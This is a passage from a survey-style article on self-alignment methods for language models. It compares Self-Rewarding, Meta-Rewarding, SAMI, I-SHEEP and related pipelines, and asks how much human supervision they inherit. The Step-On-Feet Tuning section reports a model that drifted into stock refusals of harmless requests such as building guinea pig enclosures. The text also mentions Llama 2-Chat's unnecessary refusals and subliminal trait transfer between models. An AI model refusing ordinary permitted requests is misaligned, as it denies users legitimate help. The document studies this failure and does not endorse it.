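| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.91 | 7.37 | 6.88 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 75% | 84% | 64% |
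| AlpacaEval, wins against Text-Davinci-003 | – | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| Human demonstrations | 6 | 6 | 27,540 |
| Human preference labels | 0 | 0 | 1,418,091 |

The zero in the middle column is hard to defend except as a count of new labels collected for the project. Before training the reward model on the self-made comparisons, Sun and colleagues trained it on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They also used 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a dataset they describe as synthetic, although the initials stand for Stanford Human Preferences. They say the extra data helps the reward model generalise and makes it harder to exploit.

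Other results in the paper suggest that the human data mattered. The researchers measured how often each model agreed with human choices in a held-out part of HH-RLHF.

| Model making the choice | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aligned model, judging by prompt | 68.4% | 54.3% |
| Reward model after training on existing preferences only | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Finished reward model, with matching principles | 72.1% | 71.2% |

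The self-aligned model was little better than chance at recognising the less harmful answer. The reward model reached about 70% when trained on existing preferences alone, and adding the self-made comparisons raised that by about one point. This test favours a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, because the questions come from the same dataset. Even so, this ability seems to have come mostly from human labels, while the self-made comparisons taught the reward model to follow a changing list of principles.

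The left-hand column is therefore better evidence for starting from a base model. Dromedary-2 matched LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench before its training used any preference data. The human preferences can explain only the later rise from 6.91 to 7.37, and some of that rise may reflect the length bonus, since GPT-4 was the judge. Dromedary-2's lead also depends on the test, because LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval.

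The earlier stage also used outside data. In SELF-ALIGN, the base model wrote the prompts, but for Dromedary-2 the researchers took about 150,000 prompts from existing datasets. About 90,000 of these were opening messages from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and others came from OpenAssistant and a dataset written by Databricks employees. The researchers discarded the answers, so no assistant's replies entered the training data this way.

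The sixth exemplar came from FastChat, the software of Vicuna's developers. It answers a request for birthday party ideas with an introduction, eight detailed suggestions and a closing remark. With this example in the prompt, the researchers found that they no longer needed verbose cloning. They had also moved to a newer base model, which may have contributed, but a single demonstration of a fuller answer appears to have largely replaced a training stage.

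In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues skipped SELF-ALIGN and applied reinforcement learning directly to the LLaMA-2 base model. The model's overall accuracy on a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness went from 86% to between 84% and 88%, depending on the principles. So reinforcement learning can run on a raw base model, although the reward model in this experiment still depended on the same human preferences.

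### Removing the judge

Judging was the weakest part of SALMON's self-alignment, and some researchers have tried to do without it. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a model two versions of each prompt, one encouraging an answer that follows a principle, such as being harmless, and the other encouraging an answer that breaks it. It labels the first answer as better without comparing the two. These pairs train a preference model, which guides reinforcement learning on an unaligned base model.

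The two prompts also produce answers that differ more than two samples from the same prompt would, which makes the labels more accurate. In tests on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, this method outperformed both context distillation and AI feedback of the kind used in Constitutional AI. It did so whether the model generating the pairs had 7 billion or 30 billion parameters.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the first answer is not guaranteed to be better, because a model with a limited grasp of instructions may not respond to the two prompts as intended, and its output is partly random. To address this, the researchers have the model score both answers, again using a contrasting pair of prompts. The objection applies most strongly to raw base models, the models RLCD is meant to help.

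Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, also avoid a judge. They suspect that base models already have a weak link between a principle and the behaviour it describes, and their method, SAMI, strengthens it. For each question, they draw two constitutions that contain different principles or their opposites, and the model answers under each. They then measure how likely each answer is under both constitutions. For an answer y written under constitution c₁, the share is

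share = p(y | c₁) / (p(y | c₁) + p(y | c₂))

Suppose one constitution calls for short answers and the other for long ones. If a short answer is three times as likely under the first as under the second, the first constitution's share of the sum of those two probabilities is 0.75. Training reduces −log(share), which pushes the share towards 1. A similar loss term compares the two answers under one constitution. Reducing both terms raises a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

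The researchers applied this to the base version of Mistral-7B. GPT-4 judged which answers better fitted the principles. The trained model beat the original on 66% of helpfulness questions and 77% of harm questions, and it beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on 54% and 57%. With 250 questions in each set, 54% is barely distinguishable from a tie. The final round took only six updates to the model's weights, which supports the idea that the link was already there. Training for too long made the model produce gibberish.

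SAMI still used a tuned model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, to write the principles for these tests. Fränken and colleagues then had a much weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write the principles for aligning the larger base model Mixtral-8x7B on summarising Reddit posts. The aligned Mixtral-8x7B beat Mistral-7B-Instruct in 65% of comparisons, close to the 68% it achieved with principles from Claude Opus. The abstract describes the method as working without human oversight, but human feedback went into both models that wrote principles. This dependence would be easy to remove, because a person can write a page of principles, as Sun and colleagues did.

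A tuned model is harder to replace when it writes the answers. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) tested SAMI on a wider range of tasks. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B first generated its own data, but the researchers then switched to the Instruct version as a stronger source. SAMI then beat ordinary fine-tuning in 58% of comparisons on following principles, but by that point the base model was learning from a tuned model's text.

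### Letting the base model do every job

*I-SHEEP* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relies most heavily on the base model. It starts from Llama-3 70B and six sizes of Qwen-1.5. The model writes 10,000 prompts based on the 175 Self-Instruct tasks, answers them, and scores its answers for quality and for how well they follow the prompt. The researchers discard low-scoring answers and fine-tune the base model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then generates the data for the next round, but training always restarts from the original base weights.

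This loop uses no tuned model. Humans supply the 175 tasks, the scoring criteria and a prompt from Alpaca for generating instructions. The table shows results for the largest Qwen model. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Round | IFEval, strict | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7% | 6.6% | 6.43 |
| 2 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 7.90 |
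| 3 | 41.2% | 10.5% | 7.97 |
| 4 | 42.1% | 11.2% | 5.45 |
| 5 | 44.6% | 11.8% | 5.62 |
| 6 | 42.3% | 11.6% | 5.75 |

Repeating the process helped more than generating more data at once. The base model reached 38.1% on IFEval when it produced 30,000 examples in one round, compared with 41.2% after three rounds of 10,000. But the gains stopped after five rounds for this model and after two for models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The fall on MT-Bench came from the second turn of each conversation, probably because each training example had only one turn. Small models also lost knowledge. The smallest fell from 31.2% to 12.5% on TriviaQA in three rounds, while the largest improved.

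The choice of base model made a large difference. After one round, Llama-3 70B scored 9.4% on IFEval, against 35.7% for a Qwen model of almost the same size. Liang and colleagues do not explain the gap. Qwen's pretraining may have included more instruction data, which would have acted as uncounted seed data and contributed to its higher score.

Liang and colleagues treat the first round of I-SHEEP as equivalent to Dromedary and report large improvements over it. But that round has no constitution and no exemplars of principled answers, so it does not test SELF-ALIGN. I-SHEEP shows that a base model can teach itself to follow instructions better, though it does not address whether a base model can learn to behave well.

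More recent methods with similar labels often start from models that have already been tuned. In *SEIF*, a "self-evolving" method from Ren, He and colleagues (2026), one copy of a model (the writer) writes increasingly difficult instructions and another (the follower) learns to follow them. Frozen copies of the follower filter the instructions and judge the answers. The writer gets a higher reward when the follower fails, and the follower gets one when it succeeds. The researchers call their starting point the base model, but three of the five models they used are Instruct releases from Qwen and Meta, and the other two were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so a tuned model fills every role.

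Under a looser marking scheme, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.9% on IFEval before this training and 78.6% after it. With a base model ten times larger, I-SHEEP's best score under the same scheme was 47.5%. The Instruct model is from a newer generation, so the comparison overstates the effect of tuning. Ren and colleagues also ran I-SHEEP from the Instruct model, which raised its score by only 1.9 points, to 75.8%.

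## The case for a small human-written seed

I-SHEEP showed that a raw base model can write, answer and score its own training prompts, although the model stopped improving after a few rounds. A compromise is to fine-tune the base model first on a few thousand good human-written examples. Supporters of this approach argue that the model can then follow instructions well enough to produce more training data, and judge well enough to select the best of it.

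Yuan and colleagues developed the best-known version of this approach. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed once trained, so the quality of its human preference data limits what the assistant can learn. If one model both writes answers and judges them, training may improve both skills together.

### Self-Rewarding, from M0 to M3

Yuan and colleagues fine-tune the raw Llama 2 70B model, which they call M0, on their two sets of seed data to produce M1. The 3,200 Open Assistant examples are opening exchanges in English whose answers human annotators had ranked highest. The 1,630 scoring examples teach the model to apply a five-point rubric. An answer earns points for relevance, coverage of much of the question, usefulness, clear writing from an AI assistant's perspective, and expert knowledge.

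M1 then writes four answers to each new prompt and scores each answer three times. An answer's reward is the average of its three scores, so scores of 4, 5 and 4 give a reward of 4.33. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a preference pair, unless their rewards are equal. Training M1 on these pairs with DPO produces M2, and repeating the process with M2 produces M3.

| Model | Starting weights | New training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Average answer length |
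|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Llama 2 70B base | None | – | – | – |
| M1 | M0 | 3,200 answers and 1,630 scoring examples | 9.94% | 6.78 | 1,092 |
| M2 | M1 | 3,964 self-scored pairs | 15.38% | 7.01 | 1,552 |
| M3 | M2 | 6,942 self-scored pairs | 20.44% | 7.25 | 2,552 |

The AlpacaEval 2.0 column gives the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same base model with over a million human annotations, scored 13.87%. M2 scored higher with a few thousand human examples.

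A more direct test compares M3 with a baseline fine-tuned only on the 3,200 human answers. GPT-4 rated M3 better on 62.5% of 256 prompts and the baseline better on 9.8%, with ties on the rest. M1 performed about as well as the baseline, so the improvement came from the later rounds.

Some of the improvement may be due to length, because answers became more than twice as long between M1 and M3 and judges tend to favour longer ones. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same upward trend. The improvement is therefore less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4's judging, but people can favour long answers too.

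The model improved most at tasks such as writing and role-play, but little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 57.5% for M1 to 53.1% for M3.

Two side experiments help explain why the method worked. In one, the researchers fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without pairing them with worse ones, and saw no improvement over the model trained on human answers alone. In the other, they left out the 1,630 scoring examples. The model often ignored the scoring format or gave almost everything a 4, so the first round produced only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. Later rounds still helped, but much less.

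### Who wrote the new prompts

Yuan and colleagues say that, to save time, they took their new prompts from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on human feedback. This let them prepare a fixed pool of prompts in advance.

In an appendix, the researchers tested whether their own models could write new instructions in place of Llama 2-Chat. They gave M1, M2 and M3 example prompts from the seed data and inspected the results by hand. All three models wrote new instructions in all 30 cases, but M2 and M3 often went on to answer them, so the output would need some cleaning. The test suggests that Llama 2-Chat was replaceable. The researchers did not train a model on these prompts, however, so the test doesn't show whether the win rates would have been the same.

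The choice of prompts could matter because it determines which tasks the model trains on. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains in mathematics and reasoning partly to the Open Assistant prompts, which contain few such tasks.

The researchers also used another tuned model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers with the previous checkpoint's on 253 prompts. Neither outside model wrote answers for the training data, so they had much less influence than the helpful-only model in Constitutional AI.

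### Self-Instruct and its 175 tasks

Yuan and colleagues took their way of generating prompts from *Self-Instruct*, an earlier method with a much smaller seed. For that method, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with raw GPT-3 and 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example.

Each prompt gives GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two generated by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list. The researchers discard any new instruction that is too similar to an existing one. GPT-3 then generates an input and an answer for each remaining instruction, using worked examples from other tasks as a guide. For classification tasks, it generates the answer first, because when it started with the input, it tended to produce inputs of only one kind, such as grammatical sentences for a task about finding grammatical errors.

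This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. No model judged the answers. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200 instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct.

Even so, the training raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

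Raw GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. Training on answers of the right kind and length can correct those habits even if the answers are wrong, which may be why such noisy data worked. Accuracy also mattered. When Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the model trained on them did 10% better on a set of everyday instructions. Adding more data generated by GPT-3 helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions.

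Wang and colleagues warned that their method might work best with large models. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, tried the same 175 tasks with three smaller base models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They also added reinforcement learning to improve the inputs and answers that each model writes. The reward is

r = 0.0078 × preference − 0.4421 × understandability + 0.3212 × naturalness + 0.1520 × coherence − 0.0274

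where other models supply the four scores. The preference score comes from a reward model built by the Open Assistant project, so human preferences probably have some influence on a method presented as using automated feedback. The minus sign before understandability means that text which is easier to understand earns less. Roy and colleagues treat this score as a measure of complexity.

With 15,000 instructions per model, the extra step raised ROUGE-L from 6.04 to 6.16 for Llama 2 7B, from 6.44 to 6.61 for Llama 2 13B and from 6.00 to 6.13 for Mistral. The paper emphasises that its method did better on about 64% to 66% of the tasks, but the average gains are tiny.

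All six scores are also lower than the 6.8 that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-3 before any tuning. The small models may still have learned something, because the two groups may have run the test differently. In Roy and colleagues' quality check, 58% to 65% of the small models' answers were correct, a share no lower than GPT-3's.

### Human answers, machine-written questions

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found another way to get good answers from a base model. They took the answers from text people had already written on the web and had the model write the questions. They reasoned that many web passages would be good answers if paired with the right questions.

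"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with base LLaMA models and 3,200 Open Assistant examples, selected in a way that Yuan and colleagues later followed. The researchers first fine-tuned one copy of the model on the examples in reverse, to predict an instruction from an answer. Given a web page about pruning roses, for instance, such a model might produce a request for pruning advice. They then applied this model to 502,000 passages from the web.

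A second copy, fine-tuned on the examples in the normal direction, then rated each pair out of five. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the best pairs and the human examples, rated all the pairs again with the improved model, and trained once more. About 42,000 pairs passed the stricter of the two thresholds they tested.

Training on unrated pairs did not make the model better at following instructions, however many the researchers added. Pairs selected by rating helped, but on their own they did no better than the human examples. Combining the selected pairs with the human examples worked much better than using either alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed shows the model how an assistant should answer, while the web text widens the range of topics.

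GPT-4 preferred the finished 65B model's answers to Text-Davinci-003's in 83.7% of comparisons. Guanaco 65B, trained on 9,000 examples from the same Open Assistant dataset, won 71.8%. A version of Li and colleagues' model built on Llama 2 70B reached 87.9%, below Llama 2-Chat's 92.7%. These results support the idea that a model can gain more from a small seed than it would through ordinary fine-tuning, but they also depend on a large supply of human writing beyond the seed.

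### Training again on the last round's output

M3 started from M2, which had already trained on its own judgments. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds and expected the improvement to level off eventually. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, reports results for up to seven rounds.

The researchers started with the base version of Llama 2 7B and the SELF-ALIGN prompt, including its five exemplars. They divided 7,500 questions among the rounds. In each round, the current model answered a new batch using the prompt, then was trained to give the same answers without it. No judge evaluated the answers. The idea was that a model already trained to follow instructions would make better use of the same exemplars than the base model did.

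By the third round of the first attempt, 60.4% of the answers were stock refusals. When a user asked how to build an enclosure for guinea pigs, the model replied that it lacked specific information about such enclosures. Two of the five exemplars showed the assistant declining to answer, and each round reinforced the pattern.

The researchers replaced the five exemplars with a pool of 48, of which only five were refusals, and drew four at random for each batch. The share of stock refusals fell to 23.4%. People and ChatGPT each wrote about half of the pool, and people then revised it. So some of the seed came from a tuned assistant, even though the starting checkpoint was a raw base model.

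The researchers also sorted the questions from easy to hard, treating a question as easy if the base model was confident in its answer. The table shows the seven-round run. TruthfulQA and HHH (a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) are multiple-choice here, while MT-Bench requires written answers.

| Round | TruthfulQA | HHH | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 67.9% | 4.26 |
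| 2 | 38.7% | 68.7% | 4.52 |
| 3 | 41.2% | 65.6% | 4.41 |
| 4 | 43.8% | 67.9% | 4.27 |
| 5 | 44.7% | 69.7% | 4.30 |
| 6 | 46.9% | 71.9% | 3.43 |
| 7 | 47.4% | 71.0% | 3.71 |

The model kept improving at choosing the truthful option, but its written answers peaked in the second round and were much worse by the sixth. The researchers suggest that training on its own output makes a model more certain and less varied. Certainty helps when picking one option from a list, but in written answers it also made the model more likely to stop early, which shortened the answers. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring the probability of the token that ends an answer and stopping training when that probability rises sharply.

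They also point out that a model cannot create information by processing its own output. Apart from the questions, the exemplars are the only new material in the loop, so they stop helping once the model answers equally well without them.

The decline did not appear on every test. On 101 AlpacaEval questions, the final model won 41.6% of comparisons with Text-Davinci-003 after a three-round run, 45.5% after five rounds and 50.5% after seven. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

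Starting from a stronger model did not help. The researchers repeated the process with a DPO-tuned Llama 2 7B, and its HHH score fell from 77.4% to 71.0% in three rounds, about what the base model had reached after seven. They thought the tuned model already answered so well without exemplars that it had little to learn from them.

### From a small seed to an Instruct model

Later researchers kept the self-judging loop but often did not start from a base model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by a group at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, starts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method assumes an instruction-tuned model and "no further human supervised training data".

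The researchers first fine-tuned the model on Yuan and colleagues' scoring examples, which depend on human rankings. They also reused 20,000 prompts from Llama 2-Chat 70B. They skipped the 3,200 human answers because the Instruct model could already follow instructions.

"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" has the model act as a meta-judge, in addition to answering prompts and judging the answers. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. It then takes the answer whose scores vary most, compares pairs of its judgments on that answer, and decides which judgment in each pair applies the rubric better. DPO trains the model on preferred judgments as well as preferred answers. To stop answers getting longer each round, the method uses the shortest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

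| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After fine-tuning on the scoring examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| After four rounds of Self-Rewarding | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| After four rounds of Meta-Rewarding | 39.4% | 29.1% |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, fine-tuning on the scoring examples accounted for 3.6 of the 8.5 points gained. On AlpacaEval, most of the improvement came after this step, much of it from ordinary Self-Rewarding.

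After one round of training, the meta-judge developed a bias toward judgments that gave higher scores, preferring them 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the model's judging skill only in the first two rounds.

Researchers might prefer an Instruct model because it can start with a high score. Without the length adjustment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 22.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before this training, while the much larger Llama 2 70B won 20.4% after all of Yuan and colleagues' rounds. Llama 3 is a newer generation, so tuning does not explain the whole difference.

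Descriptions of the original method changed too. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes Self-Rewarding as beginning with a fine-tuned model called M0, whereas Yuan and colleagues used M0 for the raw base model. Starting the numbering after fine-tuning makes the human-written seed easy to overlook.

When Ren and colleagues tested SEIF in 2026, they reran several of these methods from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 76.4% with Self-Rewarding and 76.6% with Meta-Rewarding, but slipped to 73.7% with instruction backtranslation. Backtranslation had added a lot to a base model with 3,200 examples but added nothing here, perhaps because the Instruct model had already learned what the method teaches.

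Some successors remove the seed data and rely on an outside judge. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports gains with no training data, but its experiments use a reward model that scores answers by preference. The researchers acknowledge that when answers cannot be checked, the quality of the reward model's judgments limits the method.

### Whether a seeded method is self-alignment

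Yuan and colleagues state at the start of their method that it assumes a base model and "a small amount of human-annotated seed data". Li and colleagues assume the same and add a collection of web text. Both groups use "self-alignment" for a process that includes this seed, so pointing out the seed does not contradict them. The term may still seem undeserved if people must first write thousands of good answers.

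*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) similarly says the human-written data gives the model a basic ability to follow instructions and evaluate answers, which the model then improves. The survey by Yang and colleagues says people "only bootstrap the system" before the model takes over.

Yuan and colleagues claim that a model can improve beyond what the seed alone would teach it. M3's large lead over the model trained only on the human answers supports this, although Llama 2-Chat supplied the prompts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* presents its results as evidence for self-improvement "without any human feedback". This conclusion is harder to defend because human feedback had shaped the scoring examples and the model that wrote the prompts.

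The word "alignment", like "self", needs to be read carefully, because Yuan and colleagues' rubric rewards relevant, useful and well-written answers but has no item about harm. They call their results preliminary and leave safety evaluation to future work.

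## What counts as human supervision when a model is inherited

A count of the human supervision in a self-alignment method can include only visible supervision, the human-written text and human labels that researchers put into a pipeline themselves, or it can also include inherited supervision, the labels used to train every model they used. Disagreements about how much supervision self-alignment needs often depend on this choice. Self-Rewarding, for example, used 4,830 seed examples, but Llama 2-Chat wrote its prompts, and Meta had collected at least a million annotations for that model. Some of those annotations arguably belong in Self-Rewarding's total too.

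Published comparisons differ in what they count as supervision. In the SELF-ALIGN paper, Sun and colleagues list 52,000 annotations for Alpaca, sourced from Text-Davinci-003. Those annotations are model-written answers, and the human labels behind Text-Davinci-003 appear as a question mark in another row. Yuan and colleagues mark which rival models learned from a stronger model's answers or from proprietary data, but they have no category for cases where a model only wrote the prompts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counts only the human data added after its starting checkpoint, so its total excludes the labels behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

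Even a narrow count of human supervision depends on whether it includes reused data. Of the 216 items in SELF-ALIGN's published count, 175 are tasks from the earlier Self-Instruct project, and Sun and colleagues wrote the other 41. Yuan and colleagues took all 3,200 of their example answers from Open Assistant, so a count of only what they wrote themselves would be close to zero. The table below treats reused data as visible because it enters the pipeline directly.

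| Pipeline | Visible supervision | Inherited supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SELF-ALIGN | 195 prompts, 16 principles and 5 exemplars (216 items); 910 identity pairs outside the published count | None through a tuned model |
| SALMON | 6 exemplars and 31 principles; 160,000 human preferences outside the published count; prompts from public datasets | None through a tuned model |
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles in each stage; 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness; 177,792 prompts from crowdworkers | Human comparisons behind the helpful-only model |
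| Self-Rewarding | 4,830 seed examples | 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preferences behind Llama 2-Chat; labels behind Claude 2 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 1,630 scoring examples | Labels behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama 2-Chat |

The two columns can overlap. Bai and colleagues may have used the same comparisons for both the helpful-only model and the later preference model, so adding the columns could count those comparisons twice.

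### The full count for Self-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues' pipeline shows how far apart the two counts can be.

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant answers | 3,200 |
| Scoring examples | 1,630 |
| Demonstrations behind Llama 2-Chat | 27,540 |
| Preferences behind Llama 2-Chat | 1,418,091 |
| Total | 1,450,461 |

The total is about 300 times the visible count. It is meant as an upper bound, since it counts all of Meta's labels toward a project that used Llama 2-Chat for one job, but it isn't a strict one because it omits public data. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, fine-tuning began with public instruction data, which the 27,540 demonstrations do not include. Meta also trained its reward models on a mixture of its own comparisons and seven public datasets, which together contain 2,919,326 comparisons. Counting all of these would raise the total to 2,951,696.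 That figure is probably too high, because Meta used only samples of some datasets, and one of them is labelled synthetic.

Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training, and counting the human labels behind that model would add an unknown number to the total. In their SALMON paper, Sun and colleagues could only put question marks where the number of labels behind an earlier Claude model should be.

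The items in the total also vary widely in how much human work they involved. For a single preference, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred one. For a demonstration, they wrote a whole answer. A model wrote the evaluations in the 1,630 scoring examples.

A bigger problem is that the total doesn't depend on how Llama 2-Chat was used. It would still be 1,450,461 if the model had written every answer and judged every pair. Yuan and colleagues trained on 10,906 preference pairs, so the total works out to about 133 of Meta's annotations per pair, even though Llama 2-Chat wrote only the prompts.

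A model's prompts pass on less of its human supervision than its answers do, because DPO does not train the new model to imitate prompts. Llama 2-Chat also based its prompts largely on examples from the Open Assistant seed data.

The choice of prompts can still affect the result. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) used one fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model to generate two sets of preference data, one from real users' prompts and the other from synthetic prompts. Training on the set from real prompts gave higher rewards and win rates, but the test prompts came from the same source as the real training prompts, which favoured that set.

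A tuned model may also avoid writing some prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes prompts while playing different personas. Only 0.7% of the prompts were repeats, and these occurred when the model refused to write prompts for certain personas. Llama 2-Chat, which Sun and colleagues describe as prone to unnecessary refusals, might also have written few prompts on sensitive subjects. If so, Meta's safety labels could have influenced Self-Rewarding through its prompts, without supplying any answers.

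### Measuring influence

A better measure would come from replacing the inherited model in one job and repeating the training:

influence = score with the inherited model − score with its replacement

Bell and colleagues' experiment with two judges for Reflect-Reasoning comes close to measuring how much an outside model contributes. The win rate was 5.5 percentage points higher with the stronger outside judge than with the starting model as judge. That difference is the outside judge's influence on the test, regardless of how many labels were used to train it.

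For Self-Rewarding, the equivalent experiment would have M1 write the same number of prompts as Llama 2-Chat, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the replacement would be trained on no human labels beyond the seed data. Researchers would also need more than one test, since changing the prompt writer might have little effect on general helpfulness but a large effect on refusals. These experiments are expensive because each substitution requires another training run. The effects of separate substitutions also may not add up when the models' jobs depend on one another.

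Looking for traces of one model in another takes less work. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on text from a Llama 2 or Mixtral model increased the student model's preference for answers from that family, but that the choice of student model affected preferences more than the source of the text did. The same labelled data can therefore have different effects on different students, and counting annotations would not reveal this.

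Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, look for traces in sentence structure. They replace the words in each answer with parts of speech and count sequences of three to five. They then average these counts for each candidate teacher and discard the patterns that distinguish the candidates least. For each teacher, they calculate

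score = (d − μ) / σ

where d is the student's average distance from the teacher's pattern, μ is the other candidates' average distance from it, and σ is the spread of those distances. A low score means that the student is unusually close to that teacher.

The researchers tested this on 12 public models descended from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Ten of them had been trained further without any more text from R1. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of test prompts, and correctly ruled it out for the two checkpoints from before the training on R1's answers. A teacher's style can therefore survive several later stages of training, but style is only part of what a model inherits. Jang and colleagues caution that a teacher may still have been involved when their method finds no match.

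Some inherited traits might not be visible in the training text. In subliminal learning, a student model sometimes picks up a teacher model's preference, such as a favourite animal, by training on unrelated text the teacher wrote. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) proposes measuring how each trait in a teacher changes a range of traits in the student, because related traits can change too. For *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output containing words, trained a new model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations. They measure how much of the first model's internal change each later model reproduces, which would measure influence more directly than counting labels.

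It is unclear how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. These experiments also train students on text the teacher wrote, so they are more relevant to a model that supplies answers than to one that supplies only prompts.

### Choosing what to count

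The visible count is usually the most useful one for a developer who wants to reuse a method. Meta has already paid for its labels, so a developer who downloads Llama 2-Chat does not have to. Lambert estimates that each preference label costs at least a dollar, so collecting 1,418,091 new ones would cost at least $1.4 million.

The visible count also works for comparing two methods that start from the same checkpoint. The Meta-Rewarding paper compares its 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with 38.8% for SPPO, which starts from the same Llama 3 model but uses a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data. Both methods benefit from the labels used to train that checkpoint, so the comparison can leave those labels out.

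However, this reasoning holds only if the next developer can get the inherited model. Anthropic did not release the models behind Constitutional AI, so anyone reproducing the method had to find or train another helpful model. The labels used to train that model are then part of the cost of reproducing the method.

Scientific claims about self-training need the broad count, because inherited labels could also explain a good result. If a model had already learned from a million human comparisons, its good behaviour after self-training might come from those comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) makes such a claim. Its method fine-tunes pretrained models on labels they generate themselves, and is intended for tasks that people can no longer label reliably. On tests that included checking mathematical answers and judging truthfulness, the method matched training on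 correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced ones.

The researchers also used the method to build a reward model and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This result shows that human preference labels are unnecessary only if the starting checkpoints had not already learned from any. The same question arises for *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025), which learns from raw text without a human-written seed or an outside teacher and reports "zero human annotations". Such claims cover only what a method adds, so a reader also needs to know what its starting model had already learned.

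The broad count needs a limit, because people wrote most pretraining text. A reasonable limit is to count only data that people produced to show or judge how an assistant should behave. This would include Open Assistant answers and Meta's preference labels, but not ordinary web pages.

The number of new human labels does not measure how much a model depends on existing assistants. Alpaca needed few new human labels but relied on Text-Davinci-003 for its training answers. Meta collected over a million labels of its own and depended much less on other companies' assistants. This dependence matters in practice because, as Jang and colleagues point out, Anthropic and OpenAI now prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

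By this standard, SELF-ALIGN is more independent than SALMON, because most of SALMON's prompts came from a collection of conversations that would not exist without ChatGPT.

### What a paper should disclose

A paper can support all of these counts by naming the checkpoint used for each of the five jobs and giving its training history. The entry for Self-Rewarding would look like this.

| Job | Checkpoint | Training history |
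|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts | Llama 2-Chat 70B | 27,540 human demonstrations and 1,418,091 human preferences, plus public instruction and preference data |
| Writes answers | M1, then M2 | Llama 2 70B base, fine-tuned on 4,830 seed examples; M2 also trained on 3,964 self-scored pairs |
| Critiques and revises | None | – |
| Judges | M1, then M2 | As for writing answers |
| Is trained | Llama 2 70B base, then M1 and M2 | Pretraining only at the start |

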